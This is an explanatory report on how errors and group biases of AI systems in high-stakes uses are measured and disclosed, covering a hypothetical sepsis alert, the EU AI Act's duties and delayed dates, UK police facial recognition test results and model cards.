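# Disclosing the errors and biases of AI systems used in high-stakes decisions

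## What there is to disclose, who knows it and who needs it

Hospitals, police forces, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a diagnosis, a job interview, a benefit or a visit from the police. All these systems make errors, and some make more errors for one group than for another. Disclosure means passing on what somebody knows about those errors, or could easily find out, to people who can act on it. It takes the form of technical documents, audits, notices to the people affected, incident reports and published investigations. Much of the law that would require disclosure in Europe does not yet apply.

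### A missed alert

A hypothetical hospital buys a system that uses each inpatient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results to score their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly, from 0 to 100. When a score passes 60, a nurse gets a message and calls a doctor. Over a year, 200 patients develop sepsis. The system misses 30 of the 150 who are under 75 and 20 of the 50 who are older. The score depends heavily on fever, and many of the hospital's older patients develop sepsis without one.

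A brochure could truthfully state that the system finds three in four cases, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the system misses 40% of cases in older patients, compared with 20% in other patients.

The company that made the system tested it on records from other hospitals before selling it. Those records include ages, so the company either has the breakdown by age or could produce it in an afternoon, but it has a commercial reason to lead with the total. It doesn't know how old this hospital's patients are, how the wards take temperatures, or what happened to the patients the system didn't flag.

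The hospital has the records of deaths and emergency transfers to intensive care, and a doctor who went through a year's worth of them would find the 20 missed patients. But 20 cases spread over a dozen wards look like bad luck when they come one at a time, and the hospital cannot tell whether other buyers see the same pattern. The nurse who receives the messages knows even less. She can recognise a false alarm when she finds that the patient is not ill, but when the system misses a patient, she gets no message that would prompt her to look again. The patient knows that a doctor decided to wait until morning, but he may not know that a system was running.

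Nobody in this hospital has to lie, or even keep a secret, for the fault to go on for years.

### The terms

The 50 missed patients are false negatives, because the system failed to flag something that was there. A message about a patient without sepsis is a false positive, because it flags something that is not there. The score of 60 is the threshold above which the system's output counts as an alert (in other systems, as a match or a recommendation). If the hospital lowers it to 50, the system will probably catch some of the older patients it now misses, but it will also send more messages about patients without sepsis. Whoever sets the threshold is trading one kind of error against the other, so a buyer learns little from an error rate quoted without its threshold.

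An error mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong under conditions that somebody can describe. For example, a system might regularly miss sepsis in patients over 75 who have no fever. A single mistake, such as a mistyped temperature, is not an error mode. Error modes are arguably the most useful thing to disclose, because people can work around them. A hospital that knows about the sepsis error mode can order extra blood tests for older patients without fever, but it can do little if it knows only that the system misses a quarter of cases.

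Bias, as a measurable property, is a systematic difference between groups of people in a system's error rates or outcomes. Here it is the gap between 40% and 20%, which is not evidence of anyone's intentions. An error mode need not involve bias. For example, a system that fails whenever laboratory results arrive late may affect every group equally.

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI systems, calls the two organisations in the story the provider and the deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) gives the amended text of Article 3, which defines both terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not anybody pays. Some American laws use the term "developer" instead. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than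 personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that builds its own sepsis alert and runs it on its wards is both a provider and a deployer.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

Article 7 of the Act offers a workable test in its list of what the European Commission must weigh before adding a new use to the Act's high-risk list. The Commission must consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group. It must also consider whether people can reasonably opt out, whether the deployer holds power over them through authority, knowledge, money or their age, and whether the result is easily reversible. Under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A feverless 80-year-old on a ward at night meets nearly all of these criteria, while someone choosing a film from a list of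 recommendations meets almost none.

When deciding which uses of AI are high-risk, the Commission must also consider harm that a use has already caused, as shown for example by reports or documented allegations to national authorities. The classification therefore depends partly on disclosure, and harm that nobody reports carries less weight.

Annex III of the Act currently lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). A separate group covers AI systems that are products regulated under EU safety law, or safety components of those products, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. This group can include medical devices, and would most likely include the hypothetical sepsis alert.

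A provider can take its system out of the listed group if it decides that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or tidies up work that a human has already finished. The provider makes this assessment itself, but it must document it and register the system, and it cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles individuals. According to Kowalski, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk.

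### Four audiences

Buyers and users need the most detail. A hospital's purchasing committee can ask for error rates by age, compare two products, negotiate over the threshold or decide not to buy. Ward staff can learn when not to rely on the absence of an alert. To do these things, they need figures for each group and a description of the conditions in which the system fails.

The people affected need less information, and they need it sooner. A hospital patient can do little with a false negative rate, but if his daughter is told plainly that the automatic alert often misses sepsis in older people without fever, she might insist on a blood test. A rejected job applicant can contest the decision or correct a wrong entry only if she knows that an AI system contributed to the decision.

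Regulators can compare what 40 hospitals report about one product, which no single hospital can do, and they can order the provider to fix it or take it off the market. They can also read material that a company would not publish.

The public includes journalists, academics, patients' groups and legislators. They cannot order anyone to act, but they can run their own tests, compare products, and embarrass a regulator that does nothing with its reports. Publication also informs hospitals that have not yet bought the system and so have no contract entitling them to the information. The main arguments against publishing everything are that it could reveal trade secrets and, in policing, compromise investigations. The AI Act accounts for both by protecting confidential business information when one company passes documentation to another, and by excluding sensitive operational data from the reports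 that police forces must make.

The timing of a disclosure affects what it can contain and whether it can prevent harm. Before a system is used, its provider can hand over documents, an independent auditor can test its results by group, and a deployer can notify the people it will affect. These disclosures come in time to prevent harm, but they can only contain what testing found. If the provider's test hospitals treated few older patients, its documents may contain nothing useful about them. Incident reports and investigations come after use and draw on what happened to real people, but they come too late to help those people, and they depend on somebody noticing the fault. Noticing it is difficult in the invented hospital, because a missed case of sepsis leaves a death certificate but no sign that the software was involved. A hospital that relied only on disclosures from before use, or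 only on those from after, would probably miss this fault.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The Act assigns duties roughly according to who knows what. The provider must test the system, state its accuracy and known limits in the instructions for use, and design it so that people can oversee it. A provider that later finds that its system breaches the Act must correct, disable or withdraw it, and inform deployers where applicable. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and monitor its performance. If using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, the deployer must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it. The deployer must report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authorities.

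Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Retraining the sepsis model on local records might count as a substantial modification, though adjusting its threshold within a range the provider had planned for probably would not. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now requires the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

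The four audiences do not get equal access to information. Regulators can demand documents and logs but must keep them confidential. The public mainly gets a database of registered systems. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system covers only the uses listed in Annex III. This duty does not cover a patient whose hospital uses an alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

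The amending law widened one route to finding bias. Every hospital record includes age, but data on ethnic origin are a special category under EU data protection law, and their use is tightly restricted. Without them, nobody can check directly whether a system fails one ethnic group more often. Providers of high-risk systems already had a legal basis for using such data in bias checks. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers and to the makers and users of other AI systems, under strict conditions such as deleting the data afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the provision expressly creates no obligation for this wider group to look for bias, so a hospital can choose not to check.

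### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the application of the three sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems, set requirements for them and divide the duties between provider and deployer. The consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the same new dates.

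| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, first bans on certain practices, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General start date, including transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

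The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the 2028 date, so the duties for the sepsis alert would not apply until then. They may also be lighter than those written in the Act, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it may limit the overlapping requirements, including those on documentation.

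Article 73, which governs incident reporting, is outside the postponed sections, so as written it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have not yet taken effect. The European Commission also does not include it among the rules whose enforcement began in August, so in practice the reporting duty probably covers few systems before December 2027.

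Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. They had a point about the authorities. In mid-2026, a year after the deadline for designating them, only a handful of member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, according to a Future of Privacy Forum summary. The lack of standards is a weaker reason to delay disclosure. Without a common method, two providers' error rates may not be comparable, but a company that already has its results broken down by age can send them to a hospital without a European standard.

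An exemption for older systems extends the delay. The Act will apply to a system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending law's preamble, the date the first unit was sold counts for every later copy of the same model. A private hospital could therefore buy the sepsis alert in 2032 and have no right to any of the documents the Act requires, provided the first copy was sold before August 2028 and the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives makers of other systems a reason not to fix faults, because a redesign that cured the alert's trouble with fever, for example, might count as a significant change and bring all the Act's duties with it.

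Data protection and medical device law continue to apply in the meantime. The United States has no single counterpart to the AI Act and relies on sector rules, state laws and some city laws. The Food and Drug Administration regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device, while New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit. An American company selling both a sepsis alert and a hiring tool would deal with separate authorities and different paperwork.

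## How error rates and differences between groups are measured

Suppose an alert screens 10,000 hospital patients, of whom 2% are seriously ill. It catches 80% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Healthy | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The system correctly classifies 160 ill patients and 8,820 healthy ones out of 10,000, so its accuracy is 89.8%. If it never raised an alarm, it would be correct about all 9,800 healthy patients, and its accuracy would rise to 98%. When few people are ill, accuracy mostly measures how well a system avoids false alarms.

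The rows of the table give two more figures. The false negative rate is the share of ill patients that the system misses (40 of 200, or 20%), and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients that it flags (980 of 9,800, or 10%). A nurse sees only the alarms, and 160 of the 1,140 alarms are right. This share, about 14%, is the system's predictive value.

Predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who have the condition. In an intensive care unit where 20% of patients are ill, the same system would raise 1,600 true alarms and 800 false ones per 10,000 patients, so two thirds of its alarms would be right. A provider therefore cannot promise a hospital a predictive value without knowing how common the condition is among its patients.

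Error rates also depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. If the hospital raises the threshold until the system catches 60% of ill patients and flags 2% of healthy ones, it produces 120 true alarms and 196 false ones, so 38% of alarms are correct. But the system now misses 80 ill patients instead of 40. Whether 784 fewer false alarms justify missing 40 more ill patients is a value judgement about nurses' time and patients' lives.

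Even a correct error rate can mislead if readers don't know what it is a share of. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts, some 1,600 times the published rate. Ten is 0.0003% of roughly 3.3 million, so the published rate presumably counts every face that passed the cameras. Someone who has just been stopped because of an alert needs the 0.5% figure.

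### Searching 19 million faces

British police also use facial recognition retrospectively, and a government-commissioned test of that system gives error rates by group at five thresholds. Few deployed systems have a public record that is as detailed or that shows as clearly what happened to the results.

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. An officer who has a picture of an unknown suspect, usually from CCTV, a phone or social media, submits it as a "probe". Software made by Cognitec compares the probe with the photographs, gives each pair a similarity score and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator looks at these candidates. If the operator confirms one, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) published by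 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales.

A wrong match can make someone a suspect because their old custody photograph happens to look like the unknown person in the probe image, though it hardly affects that unknown person.

The test results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Each had posed for custody-style pictures, smartphone and camera photographs, and selfies. The laboratory searched for the volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer's own reference photograph was in the collection for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

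The first set of searches gives the true positive identification rate, the share of searches that return the right photograph. The second set, searches for people who are not in the collection, gives the false positive identification rate, the share of those searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. Every candidate in the second set is wrong. The results are shown below as counts per 10,000 searches.

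| Threshold | Right photograph returned, when it is there | False positives, all subjects | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9,190 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 9,740 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.80 | 9,900 | 270 | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 |
| 0.75 | 9,950 | 1,310 | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 |
| 0.70 | 9,980 | 3,260 | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. A disclosure that gave rates only by ethnicity would not have shown that Black women were the most exposed to error. Subjects in their twenties had a rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for those over 41.

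Newspapers tend to report such gaps as ratios, but a ratio can shrink while errors increase for both groups. At a setting of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black subjects is well over 100 times the rate for white subjects, while at 0.70 it is only about four times as high. The lower setting is still worse for Black people, because half of the searches for a Black person who isn't in the collection now return a false candidate. The ratio is smaller because the system also makes many more mistakes about white people.

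Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false positives but creates a different gap between groups, in how often the system finds subjects who are in the collection. It finds 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects, including 83% of Black men. These misses do no direct harm to the people in the photographs, though they may matter to victims whose cases go unsolved.

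The same test can also be reported so that the software seems to make almost no errors. In searches for people who were in the collection, with no threshold applied, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 cases (99.9%), with practically no difference between groups. This figure is correct, but it leaves out everyone the system could wrongly implicate.

As with the hospital alert, how often a candidate is right depends on a base rate, in this case the share of searches in which the wanted person is in the database. If that share is one half, 10,000 searches for Black women at 0.80 would return the right photograph about 4,970 times and only wrong ones another 495 times, so a search that returned something would include the right person 91% of the time. If only one search in 50 is for someone in the database, 199 searches would return the right person and 970 would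 return only wrong ones, which lowers the 91% to 17%. For white subjects, the figure would still be about 98%. An officer who has learned from searches for white suspects that a match is nearly always correct could be badly wrong about a Black woman.

### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office had found differences between groups before this test. It updated the search algorithm in 2021, and its own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and performance that varied between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey reported this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that drew on internal police documents.

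The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in the winter of 2023. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. According to its documents, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias", and the share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

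The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, about fifteen months after the chiefs did. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the problem only the week before, "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". The elected commissioners who oversee local forces had seen no evidence that the system had harmed anyone, but they thought this was "more by luck than design", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

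The published rates do not explain the forces' complaint. The share of searches that returned potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. If the police moved from 0.80 to 0.90 and their pictures were as good as the laboratory's, it should have fallen only to about 51%. On those assumptions, a little over half of the wanted people must have been in the database to produce the 56% at 0.80, and the system would still have found 92% of them at 0.90.

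One explanation is that blurred CCTV stills score much lower than posed photographs, so the higher threshold removed many correct matches along with the wrong ones. In that case the forces had good reason to complain. Another is that the old threshold was well below 0.80 and a large part of the 56% had been false matches, in which case the forces were complaining about losing leads that had never been any good. Both could be partly true. To find out, somebody would have to check how many of a sample of the lost candidates were the right person, but the chiefs' documents, as Wilding and Boffey report them, contain only the number of leads.

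Scottish figures support the second explanation but don't prove it. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the same database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* puts the yield at 2%. But the review also found that a sizeable portion of the custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 were too poor for face matching, which would lower the yield for a different reason. Counting only matches that survive human checks is also stricter than counting candidates.

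On the test photographs, a threshold of 0.85 offered a compromise, losing fewer than two correct matches in 100 compared with 0.80 while removing over nine tenths of the false positives. The Home Office and the chiefs' council both refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the Home Office disclosed that the software finds a true match in "over 99%" of searches at the police's operational setting. In the laboratory's results, only settings of about 0.80 or lower reach that level, so the police had apparently not chosen 0.85. The Home Office's description does not show how far below 0.80 the setting might be, and for Black women that could be the difference between 990 false positives per 10,000 searches and several thousand.

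### The official defence, and what followed

The Home Office says the fault appears "in a limited set of circumstances". Its main defence is that the software does not make decisions. Police treat results as intelligence rather than evidence, two people look at every match, and officers must find corroboration before they act. By November 2025, the chiefs' council had received no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches. This is somewhat reassuring, but an arrest is a late and visible sign of error, and nobody has counted how many people police questioned because the software wrongly returned them as candidates. The laboratory's test explicitly excluded how well human reviewers catch such errors.

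In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), the policing minister Sarah Jones called the Home Office "the provider of the system" and the police forces its users. She said the forces needed the test to check that they were meeting their legal duty to consider equality. Although the information, on that account, reached the people responsible for acting on it, it did not reach the regulator or the people in the photographs.

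The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. On the same photographs, the new algorithm made no errors at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). It returned the right photograph in all 3,513 searches for people in the collection and returned nobody in the other 3,914 searches. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 95% of Black men and 90% of Black women.

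A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's second technical *Summary* (2025) claims only that some settings have no significant variation between groups. The difference matters because the police choose the setting, and the chiefs' council had already reversed a threshold change that significantly reduced the old algorithm's bias. The Home Office expected the new algorithm to start operating in 2026 and has promised to monitor it in use.

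Meanwhile, the earlier concerns persisted. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, relays the police inspectorate's findings from November 2026. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,000 searches a month, close to the Home Office's figure for the national database, so the 74% is probably comparable with the earlier 56% and 14%. If so, the police had moved even further from the cautious setting. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, that some officers relied too heavily on potential matches, and that forces did not always record their searches.

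The ICO audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, including checks on accuracy and bias. The forces accepted all of them at least in part (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). The ICO also called on other forces to follow the recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). In November the government announced plans for a statutory framework and an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards (Home Office, 2026, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*).

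### What a small test can establish

A system can complete 3,914 searches without an error and still have a true error rate above zero. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 independent cases is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a true rate of around 1% is still just about plausible after 300 cases without an error. Statisticians use the shortcut that, after no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

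By that rule, 3,914 searches without a false match would put the limit below 0.1%. But the searches were not independent, because the laboratory used about ten photographs of each volunteer, and a person who resembles a stranger in one photograph probably resembles that stranger in others. Counting people instead of searches is safer. The test included 60 Black women, and even if none of them produced a false match, up to about 5% of Black women in general might still be prone to them. The new algorithm may be much better than that, but the test included too few Black women to show it.

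The same caution applies to the old algorithm's worst figures. The laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for the 9.9% rate among Black women, so the true rate under test conditions could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. The rate for white subjects is 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04%. The standard error equals the rate when all of a group's false matches come from one person, which is probably what happened here. One more such person could have doubled the white rate and halved the ratio between the two groups. The rates still clearly differ, because even the lowest plausible rate for Black women is far above any plausible rate for white subjects.

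Tests of significance can also mislead. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if it performs identically for all groups, if the differences have no consequences for people in practice, or if the differences are not significant. A system can therefore pass on the last criterion despite a large difference if the test has few volunteers. At one low threshold, the Idemia algorithm had a false positive rate of 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but the differences between the six groups of ethnicity and sex fell just short of significance. Those differences might be due to chance, but a test with four times as many people would have been much more likely to show whether they were.

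A study that compares enough groups will also find a significant difference by chance, and the laboratory did not correct for its many comparisons. Its finding on false positives would still be significant after a correction, but its finding that the old software missed more Black than white subjects at 0.90 might not be, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

The same calculation applies to hospitals, which have fewer cases. The sepsis alert in the earlier example missed 20 of 50 older patients and 30 of 150 younger ones. The 95% interval for the older group's miss rate runs from about 26% to 54%, and the interval for the gap between the groups runs from about 5 to 35 percentage points. A year's data is enough to show that a gap probably exists, but not to measure its size precisely. With three months' data, including only about a dozen older patients,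 the hospital could not reliably tell whether there was a gap. One reason to publish the counts behind every percentage is that readers can then work out the uncertainty and several hospitals can combine their cases.

### Measures that cannot all be equal

Suppose a hospital has plenty of data and wants its alert to treat older and younger patients alike. The alert catches 80% of ill patients and flags 10% of healthy patients in both groups. But 10% of the older patients are ill, compared with 2% of the younger ones. For every 10,000 older patients, the alert raises 800 true alarms and 900 false ones, so 47% of alarms are right. Among younger patients, as in the first example, only 14% are right. Although the error rates are equal, an alarm is much more likely to be right for an older patient. Nurses who notice this may start to respond more slowly to alarms for younger patients.

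The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in 2017, in work on scores that predict reoffending. Write *p* for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the predictive value. Then:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting alarms. In a group of *N* people, a system raises FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* false alarms and (1 − FNR) × *p* × *N* true ones. Dividing the first count by the second gives the number of false alarms for each true one, which, by the definition of predictive value, is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting these two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the formula. With the figures from the first example, 0.0204 × 6.125 × 0.8 gives 0.1, the 10% false positive rate.

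If two groups have different base rates, the first term on the right differs between them, so at least one of the other quantities must differ too. If the hospital insisted that alarms be right 47% of the time and that the system catch 80% of ill patients in both groups, the false positive rate would have to be 1.8% for younger patients and 10% for older ones. Healthy older patients would then get false alarms more than five times as often. In practice, the hospital would probably have to raise the threshold for younger patients to meet these requirements, and would miss more of those who are ill. Better engineering shrinks these differences but cannot eliminate them while any errors remain.

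These measures conflict unless the groups have the same base rate or the system makes no errors at all. In the Idemia results, the system had no false positives and no misses on good photographs of 401 people, so every measure was equal for every group, whatever the base rates.

Base rates can also be wrong. If a hospital has long overlooked sepsis in older patients, its records will show fewer cases among them than there were. Arrest records show whom the police arrested, which is an imperfect guide to who committed crimes. Equalising predictive value against such records may build their errors into the new system.

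When base rates differ between groups, no system that makes errors can satisfy every definition of fairness, so a claim that a system is "unbiased" has no clear meaning until the deployer names the measure. The choice should depend on whom the errors harm. For a sepsis alert, the false negative rate probably matters most, because a missed patient may die. For a face search, the false positive rate describes the risk to people in the database, and the predictive value helps an officer decide how far to trust a match. Employers often use impact ratios, which compare how often a hiring tool selects people from each group but do not count errors. If the deployer also publishes the underlying counts, readers can calculate the other measures and dispute the choice.

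### Why the figures go out of date

A test result describes how one version of the software performed at one threshold on one set of people and data. Some of these conditions change as soon as the system is deployed, and the rest change over time.

The National Physical Laboratory showed how the mix of people searched for affects the measured error rate. With equal numbers of probes from each group and a threshold of 0.70, the old algorithm returned a false candidate in 34% of searches for people who were not in the collection. When the laboratory weighted the groups by their shares of arrests, the figure dropped to 13% with the same software and threshold, because most of the people arrested were white men, for whom the software makes the fewest errors. An average from a balanced test would have greatly overstated the overall error rate for the police. It would also have hidden that Black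 women made up about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the false candidates.

The data also differ between the test and actual use. The laboratory's photographs had visible faces and open eyes, and for several types of picture the photographer retook any that came out blurred. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that the threshold may need adjusting. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test collection, so each probe has about 100 times as many chances of being matched to a lookalike. Both differences could make errors more common in use than in the test, and a setting that produced no errors on 180,000 photographs may produce some on 19 million. In a hospital, the data might change because a new laboratory machine reports slightly higher readings or a new form leads nurses to take temperatures less often.

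A new use can change who suffers from an error even if the error rate stays the same. The Home Office is considering the Idemia algorithm for a service in which an officer photographs someone in the street and immediately searches for their face. The pictures would be better than CCTV stills, but the consequences of a false match would now fall on the person standing in front of the officer.

Error rates can also change between software versions. An update can introduce faults that the last test did not find, while a deployer that does not update can miss improvements. The police's version of the Cognitec software dates from 2020, and the company had updated it several times before the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Results for one company's product also do not carry over to another's.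 An earlier test of a different algorithm, used by the Metropolitan Police, found no variation between groups in searches after the event, according to *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*.

Deployers therefore need to test locally before they start using a system, and again whenever the software, threshold, data or purpose changes. Some already check for problems themselves. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police identified possible problems with accuracy and bias in its live facial recognition and paused its use before the regulator's auditors arrived.

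The hard part of a local test is finding the cases the system missed. In the first example, 40 of the 8,860 patients whom the system did not flag are ill, so a doctor who reviewed a random 300 of those records would expect to find one or two of them. Working backwards from known cases is much quicker. The hospital can list every patient whom doctors eventually diagnosed, check whether the alert fired in time, and count the misses by age, sex and ward. Police can similarly run the original CCTV picture from a solved case through the system and check whether it returns the person whom other evidence identified. Both methods leave out cases that nobody diagnosed or solved, so they probably make the system look somewhat better than it is.

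## Model cards and instructions for use

A hospital choosing an AI system cannot yet test it on its own wards, so it depends on the provider's documentation. This is usually a model card, a short standard document covering the system's purpose, data, tested performance and known limits.

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Developers often released trained models with little more than an overall accuracy figure, and other people then used them for purposes nobody had tested. The proposed card's nine parts cover the model and its version, its intended uses, the factors likely to affect its performance, the measures chosen to assess it, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats.

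The proposal's main innovation was to have developers report results for each group of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women. One of its two example cards covers software that detects smiles in photographs. The breakdown by age and sex showed that the software was wrong unusually often when it classified an older man as smiling.

### A limitation that a nurse can use

The provider of a sepsis alert could write that "performance may vary in populations that differ from the training data". That is true of practically every AI system, and a nurse can't act on it.

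A usable entry on a known error describes when it occurs in terms a clinician can check at the bedside, such as "no temperature of 38°C or higher in the past 12 hours" rather than "atypical presentation". It also gives the direction of the error, because "less accurate" could mean more false alarms, in which case the clinician should be more skeptical of alerts, or more missed cases, in which case the absence of an alert should be less reassuring. The entry should also state the size of the error, the group it affects most and what the clinician should do.

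Suppose somebody at the hypothetical hospital goes back to the year's 200 sepsis cases and sorts them by fever as well as age.

| | Missed, no fever | Missed, fever |
|---|---|---|
| 75 and over | 16 of 22 | 4 of 28 |
| Under 75 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 130 |

Among patients with a fever, the system misses about one in seven in both age groups. It misses twice as large a share of older patients overall mainly because far more of them have no fever. A card that gave only the age gap would lead nurses to distrust the system for older patients with a fever, for whom it works as well as for anyone else. They would also go on trusting it for a 50-year-old without a fever, although it misses half of such cases. A better entry would look like this:

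| | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | No temperature of 38°C or higher in the past 12 hours |
| Direction | False negatives: the patient has sepsis and the system sends no alert |
| Size | Missed 26 of 42 such patients (62%, 95% interval 47% to 75%), compared with 24 of 158 patients with a fever (15%) |
| Group most affected | Patients aged 75 and over: 22 of 50 had no fever, compared with 20 of 150 younger patients |
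| What to do | Do not take the absence of an alert as reassurance. If the patient is newly confused or breathing fast, call a doctor and ask for blood tests |
| Basis | Software version 3.2, threshold 60, one hospital, 12 months, diagnosed cases only |

The last row lets readers judge whether the entry still applies after an update or a change of threshold. The nurse can act on the entry, although reviewers who know about a limit do not necessarily catch more errors.

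### Three official versions

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply "instructions for use" with contents similar to a model card's, though the Act does not use that term. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration included an example model card in a draft for medical device makers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, part of the US health department, sets the conditions for certifying health-record software. Its *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists 31 "source attributes", or items of information, that certified software must make available about predictive tools such as sepsis alerts.

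| | AI Act, Article 13 | FDA example card | ONC source attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Optional | Binding from January 2025 until 28 December 2026 |
| Systems | High-risk AI systems | Medical devices that contain AI | Predictive tools supplied with certified record software |
| Readers | Deployers | Users, healthcare staff and the public | "A limited set of identified users" at each customer |
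| Performance | Expected accuracy and how the provider measured it | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with 95% intervals | Validity in the developer's own data and in outside data |
| Groups | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Known biases and poorly represented groups | Fairness in the developer's own data and in outside data |
| Limits | Known or foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy or create risks | Known failure modes and unsuitable inputs | Known risks, limitations and inappropriate uses |
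| After sale | Maintenance, updates, logs and human oversight | Local testing, monitoring and updates | Monitoring, local results and update schedule |

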